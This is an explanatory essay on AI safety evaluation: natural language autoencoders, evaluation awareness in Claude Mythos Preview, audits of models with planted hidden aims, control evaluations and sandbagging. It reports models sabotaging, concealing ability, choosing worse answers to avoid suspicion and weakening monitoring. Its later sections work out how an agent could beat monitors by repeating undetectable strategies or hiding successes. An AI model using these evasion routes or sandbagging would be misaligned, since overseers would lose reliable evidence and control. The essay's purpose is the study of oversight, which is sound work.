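Probes, features and steering vectors all leave researchers with a good deal of interpreting to do. A natural language autoencoder produces a description in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. The researchers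 train both to reduce the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The idea is that if the activation can be recovered from a text, the text must contain much of the same information. The trained systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries of what the model has just read, then penalising it for drifting too far from that starting point.

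The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the description included a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and the model usually ended the line on "mouse" or "house".

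A single description that mentions a secret aim would be a striking lead but would prove little, because the verbaliser sometimes invents details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the text. Inventions about the text are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims which recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Good evidence of a hidden aim would therefore recur in many places, go beyond what the text already says, and agree with the results of a different method.

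### How often Mythos Preview recognised tests

Anthropic's measurement of test recognition in Mythos Preview shows that these descriptions can add a lot but need careful use. The system card reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite showed evidence that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Researchers applied the verbaliser just before each of the model's turns and had another model judge whether the description mentioned an evaluation. They left out scenarios that openly told the model about a test.

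The 29% figure depends on what is counted. One investigation can contain several conversations that look separate to the model, and 71.3% of these conversations showed no unspoken awareness of being evaluated. The 29% appears to be the remainder. Awareness appeared in only 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Most full investigations contained some awareness, but some end with a debriefing that openly discusses evaluation.

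For comparison, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company. They found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) and no spoken awareness. Anthropic reports similar contrasts elsewhere. Descriptions mentioned an evaluation in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test and 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

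Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the measure falls when they rewrite a scenario to be more realistic, and found that it does. This is good evidence that the tool responds to how test-like a scenario is, but weaker evidence about belief, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and might detect an artificial scenario from information in the activations even if the original model had not concluded that it was artificial. A probe that Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the 29% is best treated as a rough estimate.

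The effect on behaviour seems to have been modest. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores in the scenarios where unspoken awareness was most common. It also suppressed three related directions in an early version of the model, with random directions as a control. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through helping people with harmful requests. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 without steering.

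Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, alongside its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in extreme cases. But its 24-hour alignment review of an early version, carried out before staff could use the model widely as an agent, had missed the most worrying behaviour that followed. The review included tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, but the behaviour was rare and arose in long sessions that the tests imitated poorly. Partly for that reason, Anthropic found it only by monitoring the model's real work inside the company.

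### Audits of models with planted aims

An audit as accurate as the probe in the example would catch 95% of agents with a harmful hidden aim and wrongly flag 1% of the others. It would raise the company's initial estimate of 10% to about 91% if it found something, and lower it to about 0.6% if it did not. But nobody knows the error rates of real audits, because nobody has a collection of models whose naturally acquired hidden aims are already known. Researchers therefore plant aims in models and test whether auditors can find them.

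Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced this kind of game. The researchers taught a model about errors in the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it believed those systems would reward, including things its training had not reinforced. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three found it.

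In 2026 Anthropic gave a similar model to automated auditors. The model's hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and the auditors had to find the single explanation behind them. They succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The auditors had no access to the training data that had planted the motive. Earlier successes with interpretability had relied on tracing odd behaviour back to such data, and a real hidden aim may have no such obvious source. The autoencoder more than quadrupled the success rate, but auditors that fail at least 85% of the time can't show that a model has no hidden motive.

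Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of cases by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned a behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version to resist confessing, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An automated auditor made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

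| Auditor's tools | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus text completion with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The best tool had no access to the model's internals. It had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, from varied starting points supplied by a helper model. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

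Part of the problem was the auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. When it investigated a model that cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same features. Writing nine months later, Barez and colleagues still report no clear gains for interpretability agents from activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words.

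Averaged over tools, auditors found the planted behaviour in only 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group of models. If an audit had this chance of finding a real hidden aim and never flagged a model without one, a clean result would lower the company's 10% estimate to about 8%. With the best tool's 58.0% success rate, the estimate would fall to about 4.5%.

The most encouraging audit result relied little on interpretability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being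 a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Without him, the automated agent's reports and average scores would have revealed only one of the three. The agent had usually flagged the damning transcripts of the other two, but they got lost among thousands when it wrote its summary. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and all of them sometimes took openly destructive actions. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and a model that recognises an audit might avoid incriminating itself. The test is therefore good evidence that the company would notice a blatant saboteur, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a careful one.

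### Aims that nobody planted

The way researchers plant aims may also make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a finished model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. An aim that forms gradually over a long training run could be spread more widely. In their experiment, models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. A model that developed an aim because training happened to reward it might never have read a description of that aim.

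Anthropic compared the model Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had become more common, but the researchers found it hard to trace the change to particular internal representations, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different points in training. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for telltale phrases. They could already see and measure these behaviours, whereas they would have less evidence of a hidden aim.

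Auditors in a game also know roughly what they are looking for. Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark has something planted in it, so an auditor never has to decide that there is nothing to find. In a real audit, most oddities may be ordinary flaws. Even in the saboteur test, one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which made it look more suspicious.

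A real aim might sometimes be easier to detect than a planted one. If it shaped much of a model's training, it could influence a large share of the model's actions, and so leave more evidence than a planted quirk that appears only when someone mentions AI regulation. Nobody yet knows how often that would happen. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted aim because it isn't known which kind best resembles a real one.

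### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the company examines its agent with all of these tools and finds no sign of a hidden aim. Barez and colleagues regard false confidence after such a result as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit (a set of connected components that produces deception). The circuit could be in the other 70%. They want teams to report how much they examined and to claim only that they found nothing in that part, though in practice the percentage is usually unknown.

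A detailed explanation can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In 2023 researchers published an account of how small neural networks learn group operations, a task from abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. If careful researchers twice gave incomplete accounts of small networks that do one well-defined mathematical task, a supposedly complete account of a leading model would deserve a lot of suspicion.

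The compute required makes full coverage harder still. One of the more detailed methods already needs thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues consider it intractable for the largest models. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic finds it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Probes need little enough compute to run everywhere but give only coarse information. The survey also warns that sufficiently capable models could learn to represent information in ways that resist inspection, which would make current error rates a poor guide to future ones.

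### The 2027 target and two research programmes

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue a complete account of models anyway. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the hoped-for tool to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

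Developers would eventually like to show that a model has no hidden aim. The argument for complete understanding is that this requires an account that leaves no unexamined part of the model where such an aim could be, although partial evidence can show that a model lied on a particular occasion. A tool that finds only known kinds of problem could miss the unfamiliar ones that matter most. Barez and colleagues use the term "ambitious interpretability" for the search for complete and faithful descriptions of a model's mechanisms, or for new designs that are easier to interpret from the start.

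Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for a more pragmatic programme in December 2025. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise, so researchers should choose goals that do not require completeness. If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, for example, they might ask whether it was scheming or merely confused. The team describes this as narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration, meaning that researchers look for enough evidence about one incident and do not try to prove that the model is aligned everywhere.

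The pragmatic team also thinks interpretability can help with control, though it considers the field's advantage there limited. Besides probes that take little compute, it suggests using interpretability to investigate whatever a monitor flags, so that people spend less time on false alarms. It admits that current methods have a serious gap. Most study how a model produces a single token, while the most interesting behaviour of recent models depends on long chains of reasoning, in which each token affects the ones that follow.

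Advocates of ambitious interpretability are right that only a nearly complete account of a model could establish that it has no hidden aim. But such an account may not be achievable before developers have to decide how to use their models, and Barez and colleagues note that even extensive reverse engineering can leave several explanations that fit the evidence. The pragmatic programme is easier to defend on present results, but it leaves the company's question about its agent unanswered.

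Most of what researchers have produced since fits the pragmatic programme. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a regular digest of research papers, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as a first filter against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The probes cost orders of magnitude less than filters built from language models. This is a success, but on an easier problem, because developers can collect plenty of jailbreaks to learn from.

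Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One investigation examined why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as something other than English. This helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, which reveals concepts that a model uses in multi-step reasoning but may not write down.

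The 2027 target still looks distant. The tools can now reveal some problems that aren't evident from what a model says, which was barely possible when Amodei wrote. Detecting "most" problems "reliably" would require much more than success in 12–15% of attempts on a model with a single planted motive. Progress has been fast enough that the target could look closer within the year, but success on planted aims alone would not show that it had been met.

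### Access for outside evaluators

Nearly all of the internal evidence about Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic, because few others can see their activations. Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that outside evaluators also need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. For Mythos Preview, Apollo cites 0.8% for spoken awareness and 6.5% for unspoken awareness, which appear to be shares of turns. An evaluator who could read only the text would have missed most of this awareness.

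Apollo Research asks for three changes. Developers should give outside evaluators a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safety training. A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests should let outside evaluators do the same. Outside evaluators should generally have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer shows that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo suggests that the European Union could write such standards into its guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art testing.

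The obvious objection is that wider access to a model's internals makes it easier for secrets to leak. Apollo answers that evaluators could work inside isolated environments, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the details. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it tests models for developers. Some of its case seems overstated. It tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every test done without such access, but Hsu and Arnesen found that merely stating that an agent was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate.

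Sheshadri and colleagues' auditors did best without seeing any internals, so outsiders with better prompting tools might find more problems than outsiders with activations and no good way to use them. Yet the same paper cites an earlier auditing game in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging. The need for access is also clearer for checking a developer's claims than for finding new problems. Without the activations, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement behind the 29%, or test whether the verbaliser's output reflected the model's beliefs or only the fact that the scenarios looked artificial.

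## What does a control evaluation measure, and what does it assume?

The company can't yet use behavioural tests or interpretability to predict what its coding agent would do if it gained the ability to edit the code that monitors it. In a control evaluation, the company instead assumes that the agent is misaligned and will try to do serious harm, and measures how often the agent would succeed.

### A red team in the agent's place

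Google DeepMind describes the procedure in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In the scenario, a human red team controls every model the developer does not trust and tries to cause a safety violation despite the safeguards. The violation is harmless, such as stealing dummy data, and stands in for a real one.

Evaluators score both harm and usefulness, because a company could reduce harm to zero by blocking everything the agent does. Redwood Research describes the defenders' job as preventing attacks without hurting an honest model's performance on its ordinary work, so evaluators also need results for an honest model under the same safeguards. In a hypothetical example, the red team succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts without safeguards and 6 of 100 with them, while an honest agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without safeguards and 72 with them. The safeguards reduce successful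 attacks by 90% and the honest agent's completed tasks by 10%.

It helps to split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Behavioural tests and alignment audits mostly provide evidence about the first two probabilities. A control evaluation sets both to 1 and estimates the third. Testers don't have to wait for a rare attempt, because the red team makes one in every run.

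Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a single result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget, then checked eight sets of tests against that limit. The tests were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Control evaluations avoid part of this shortfall because they don't have to wait for a model to misbehave, but they still need many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a red team would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row. The attempts would also have to be roughly independent, so 3,000 variations on one idea would not be enough.

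### Why recognising the test does less damage

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator had wanted to learn what the model would choose to do in a real situation, but the model so often mentioned that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A control evaluation measures how much harm a red team can do. It assumes that the agent is misaligned, so the agent's good behaviour in other tests does not affect the result. The red team knows that it is in a test, and if it includes a model, evaluators can tell that model to attack. The model could still distort the result by not really trying.

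The problem of evaluation awareness can also recur in the safeguards. Many of them use a second model to check the agent's work, and evaluators usually treat this monitor as trusted, so the red team does not replace it. Redwood Research proposes calling a model trusted if its behaviour in the evaluation is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every safety-critical respect. A monitor that was careful in tests but lax in deployment would not meet this definition, and a developer that trusted it would overestimate how well protected it was. Developers can reduce this risk by using a weaker model as the monitor, because it is less likely to be capable of scheming. They still have to make some judgement about that model's alignment, but this is easier than judging the agent's.

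### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds, and illustrates each with a reason why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the model | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
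| Control | It could not cause one with these safeguards in place | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. The company can't argue inability for its coding agent, because an agent that writes much of a company's code can put a serious flaw in it. Behavioural tests and interpretability could in principle support an argument from trustworthiness, but they currently miss too many hidden aims. Deference requires an AI adviser already shown to be trustworthy. Control is therefore the argument the company has the best chance of making now.

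*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that only inability arguments had well-established methods, and that nobody had yet stress-tested the other three kinds, including control, in the real world. It added that the stakes will be higher by the time developers depend on them. Six months later, Google DeepMind described inability and control as the most concrete approaches available, but expected both to be insufficient for highly capable systems.

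An argument from control is similar to an argument from inability, except that it takes safeguards into account when assessing what a model is able to do. It therefore fails if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and runs it without safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition. They also point out that a developer who relies on a monitoring model needs a separate argument that the monitor is trustworthy, so a control case often includes a small trustworthiness argument.

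### Is the red team good enough?

In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues outline how a developer could argue that a hypothetical agent used inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims: the red team draws out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the evaluation, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the evaluation to real use. If these claims hold, the developer can treat the red team's success rate as an upper limit on the risk. That limit is too low if the red team is less able than the agent.

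Clymer and colleagues note that the red team has some advantages over a misaligned agent in real use. It knows the safeguards in detail, can get help from AI, and can more easily refine an attack after it fails. A misaligned agent might lose its access after its first attempt. Google DeepMind recommends giving red teams further, unrealistic advantages so that the test errs on the side of caution. If a red team with these advantages still fails, that is fairly good evidence that a somewhat stronger agent without them would fail too.

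But a red team can't test a strategy that nobody on it has thought of. In 2018, many papers at a leading machine-learning conference proposed defences for image classifiers based on the same general idea. Within a few months, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks that fully defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. Google DeepMind uses this episode to show why evaluators need strong attacks, and cautions that stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at providing guarantees.

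The problem gets worse as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that a red team's results become difficult to justify as an upper limit once a model's abilities are comparable to human experts'. A co-author of the safety case sketch wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* that control seemed robust mostly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers". He expected great uncertainty once models matched top human talent and worked much faster. The agents that now write most of the code at some AI companies are much closer to that point.

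The limit might hold for longer because a model also has to do its job, so it can't devote all its computing power to planning how to evade safeguards. It might therefore produce superhuman work without being able to out-plan a red team that does nothing but plan. Clymer and colleagues raise this possibility but are unsure how far it extends. That depends partly on the safeguards, since the less time an agent has to work and plan undisturbed, the easier it is for a red team to keep up.

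### Does the test match real use?

Korbak and colleagues' second claim is that the safeguards work as well in deployment as they did in the evaluation. Evaluators can't run a real catastrophe, so they need stand-in tasks that resemble the real threats. A company has to think of a threat before it can build a task to test it, and some threats may unfold over longer periods than any evaluation can simulate. *Takeaways* reports that the design of an evaluation depends heavily on the safeguards and threats involved. After working on the sketch, the *Takeaways* co-author thought that a lot of human judgement would always be needed, although he had once imagined that evaluators could feed a red team, some safeguards and some computing power into a "magical box" and get out a reliable limit on risk.

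A control evaluation also assumes that the safeguards stay as they were when tested. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk by a speaker from the UK institute, warns that a misaligned model would quickly notice a lapse in them. Agents can also cause a lapse, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's internal monitoring. If a company evaluates its safeguards in March and an agent disables one in May, the March result no longer describes the company's protection, even if the agent and its tasks haven't changed.

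### Many small harms or one large one

How good a safeguard has to be depends on how many attempts a harm requires. Let $c$ be the chance that the safeguards catch any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - c)^n.$$

A monitor that catches only 10% of attempts has about a 96% chance of catching at least one attempt out of 30. If the agent needs 30 separate acts of sabotage to ruin a research project, the company will probably find out. But if the agent can do irreversible harm in a single act, such as sending the model's weights to an outsider, the monitor has only a 10% chance of catching it.

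The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because, with this monitor, about nine attempts on average would succeed before the first catch. The company has to be able to tolerate or repair the damage from those nine. If an act is irreversible, the monitor also has to catch it before it takes effect.

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. If staff dismissed half of all genuine alarms at random, the effective catch rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and the chance of stopping the agent at least once in 30 attempts would fall from 96% to about 79%. The effect is worse if staff have learned that a certain type of alarm is nearly always false, because they may then dismiss every alarm of that type, and further attempts would not make the agent any more likely to be stopped. This could easily happen with the fairly accurate probe in the earlier example, since nearly all of its alarms were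 false.

The 96% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. They may not be, because the 10% could be an average over many strategies, some of which the monitor can never detect, and an agent might use the same strategy every time. In every row of the table below, the monitor catches 10% of attempts on average, and the agent picks one strategy at random and repeats it 30 times.

| Share of strategies the monitor never detects | Catch rate for the other strategies | Chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts |
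|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the third row, the chance would stay at about 50% even if the agent made 3,000 attempts. In the last row, 30 attempts are no easier to catch than one.

Stacking different safeguards adds less protection when their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail at once in one case in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

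The table still favours the monitor because the agent picks its strategy at random. In their control arguments, Clymer and colleagues assume that a misaligned model uses the best strategy available to it. An agent that knew which strategies the monitor could not detect would use one, and in every row but the first the monitor would never catch it. The agent may have no safe way of finding out which strategies these are, but a company that wants a worst-case figure shouldn't count on that. It should look at the red team's most successful strategy as well as the average over all strategies.

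### Do the results carry over to new models?

Developers release new models every few months, so it matters how much of an evaluation they can reuse. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wanted alignment auditing to have a number that researchers agree they should be improving, as many other branches of machine learning do. Marks proposed the rate at which automated auditors succeed on a standard set of test models, but acknowledged that control is closer to this ideal by design, because control researchers can already measure how often a scheming model fails to cause harm in standard settings. In the discussion below the post, a control researcher said the main advantage will come when developers have models that actively pose a risk, because control researchers will still have a number to measure and improve.

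The reasoning is that control evaluations are largely capability tests, so a new architecture or training method matters only if it makes the model better at causing harm, and evaluators can check that by running the same tasks again. Audits are harder to reuse on new models because, as Marks notes, changes in a model's abilities, architecture or training may all change what a useful test model looks like. Test models can also be slow to build. The model with a hidden objective that Anthropic's four teams investigated took an estimated 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks thought a second of similar quality might take 1.5 to 3.

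Audits have partly caught up since then. In August 2025 Marks counted only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and six months later Sheshadri and colleagues published 56. Auditors now have a standard score too, but only for planted aims. Marks suggests getting closer to real aims by testing auditors on released models whose faults were discovered later, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. This would help with faults that people eventually notice, but a well-hidden aim might never be discovered and included in the tests. Control evaluators avoid this problem because they can check directly whether the dummy data got out.

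How a model reasons also matters, not just how capable it is. Some safeguards depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and a new model that did more of its reasoning internally would weaken them even if it was no more capable than the old one. Evaluators would probably discover this if they gave the new model to the red team and reran the evaluation, but they would miss it if they assumed that equal capability meant equal risk.

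Rerunning old tasks can also give false reassurance. A more capable model may be able to use strategies that the old tasks don't allow, and a red team that could match last year's model may not match its successor. A low success rate on the old tasks could mean only that the tasks were out of date. Control evaluators have to keep revising their tasks and strengthening their red team, which takes skill and imagination as well as computing power.

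The method of a control evaluation therefore carries over to new models better than its results do. If the company replaces its coding agent with a stronger one, it can keep its way of scoring harm and usefulness, and probably most of the test environment. But it can't reuse the old success rate, so it needs new attempts by a red team as capable as the new agent, and new tasks for anything the old agent couldn't do.

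## Can a model spoil a control evaluation by holding back?

A red team should be at least as capable as the agent it plays. For the newest and most capable agent, the only red team that clearly meets this standard may be the agent itself, or a close relative trained on much the same data. The company would then be relying on the model it distrusts to test the safeguards against that model. An agent with a hidden aim could make the safeguards look stronger than they are just by sandbagging, which means deliberately attacking less well than it could. The agent would benefit because the company might then widen its permissions.

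### Unable, unwilling or hiding

A model may fail to break the safeguards because it can't or because it chooses not to. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a news article about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Kumari reports that the company gives two broad reasons why a model might underperform in a test. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces.

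All of these produce the same record of failed attacks, but they should respond differently when testers intervene.

| Why the attack failed | Likely effect of training away refusals | Likely effect of training on the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Little change | Gradual improvement |
| The model objects to attacking | Better attacks | Better attacks |
| The model is hiding its ability | Possibly little change | A sudden jump, unless it can resist the training |

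Honest reluctance is the easier problem, because a model that objects will often refuse openly, and developers can make a version that complies with harmful requests. If they overlook the reluctance, though, they will measure what the model tends to do, which a control evaluation is supposed to leave out. They could learn little from the result about a successor with the same skills and worse aims.

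### How hidden successes change the bound

Suppose the red team makes $n$ independent attempts and never succeeds. The 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 1% for 300 attempts. Now suppose that the red team conceals a share $h$ of the successes it could have had. Testers see successes at a rate of only $p(1-h)$, so the 1% applies to that product, and the bound on the true rate becomes

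$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-h)}.$$

| Share of possible successes concealed | 95% upper bound after 300 failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| Four in five | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |
| All | No bound |

Testers don't know $h$. If they knew that the red team was concealing four successes in five, they could restore a 1% bound with 1,500 attempts, but if it conceals all of them, no number of attempts will help. The formula also assumes that the model conceals successes at random. If it conceals the most damaging ones, the bound on the average is an even weaker guide to the worst case.

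Concealment is also most likely in the situation that control is meant to cover, where the agent has a harmful hidden aim. The earlier example used an invented 10% chance of such an aim. If an agent with that aim would make one serious attempt, a 1% bound on success puts the risk of serious harm at no more than 0.1%. If it would have concealed four in five of its successes in the evaluation, the bound on success rises to 5% and the bound on the risk to 0.5%. If it would have concealed all of them, the evaluation can't put the risk below the original 10%. The 1% bound is more likely to be accurate for an agent without a hidden aim, which has no such reason to conceal anything, but that agent would make no attack for control to stop.

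Measuring safeguards badly does harm when the company acts on the result, for instance by giving the agent access to the monitoring code because 300 attacks failed. The measurement itself doesn't weaken the safeguards.

### Opus 4.6 and a nearly circular argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February shows how this problem arises. It assesses Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Part of the evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model has to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when it could reason in writing that a monitor could read, and in 16% when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that a model this skilled, with a real hidden goal, would very probably get caught.

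That conclusion depends on the model having tried. Anthropic had used different prompts but had not trained the model for the task, and acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. A second test asked whether the model could misbehave so rarely that it would pass testing but still misbehave at least once in wide use. Anthropic judged that it had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability on this test and put no confidence in the results.

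Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to sandbag on mathematics and software tests because it had trained the model to do well on such tasks. It had not trained the model for or against sabotage tests, and it found sandbagging harder to rule out there. It still thought sandbagging was unlikely, mainly because it had little reason, given its training methods and its experience with earlier models, to expect a dangerous hidden goal.

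Anthropic's argument is nearly circular. It uses the low sabotage scores to argue that the model could not hide a dangerous goal from the alignment assessment, and it trusts those scores partly because it doesn't expect the model to have such a goal. The argument isn't fully circular, because the evidence about training and earlier models doesn't come from the sabotage tests. But the main advantage of a control evaluation is that it doesn't rely on a judgement about the model's aims, and this estimate of the model's ability does.

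In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argues more bluntly that a model's failures on such tests deserve little trust because the model has an incentive to fail. thezvi was also suspicious because Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessors in some SHADE-Arena conditions. Anthropic had another model look for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, and reported no evidence of sandbagging that would affect its decisions. As thezvi notes, this check works only if a sandbagging model sometimes reveals the sandbagging in its reasoning. For SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's staff read only a handful of transcripts.

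### Mythos Preview and the August concession

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview described more thorough attempts to draw out the model's ability. On SHADE-Arena, the model succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of transcripts with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Optimising the prompts did not significantly improve the result, and a version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

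These checks are good evidence that honest reluctance was not lowering the score. They are much weaker evidence against deliberate hiding, because a model with its own reason to look weak could keep that reason after it stopped refusing. Anthropic did not rule out sandbagging from other motives, because it had not trained Mythos Preview on the specific tasks and thought the model could probably recognise them as tests.

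In one transcript from a separate evaluation of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several submissions that were all unfairly good, and it deliberately chose one of the worse-scoring ones to look less suspicious. This was a single case, and the model seems to have been covering up an unfair advantage rather than a dangerous ability. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its results, but less confident than for earlier models.

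Even if the model was not sandbagging, the tests may also have underestimated its ability to act covertly. The secret it had to keep was written in its prompt, and a model may be more likely to reveal such a secret than an aim that exists only inside the model.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument on misalignment by claiming that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, its term for the ability to undermine the oversight that evaluates a model and limits its behaviour. Among the main limitations of its case, the report lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. Kumari adds that Anthropic thinks models may understand their monitoring better than researchers realise, and that a model could deliberately do worse on dangerous-capability tests, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

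In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if that first claim were wrong and the models did have strong covert capabilities. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, where a model with such capabilities could be hiding them.

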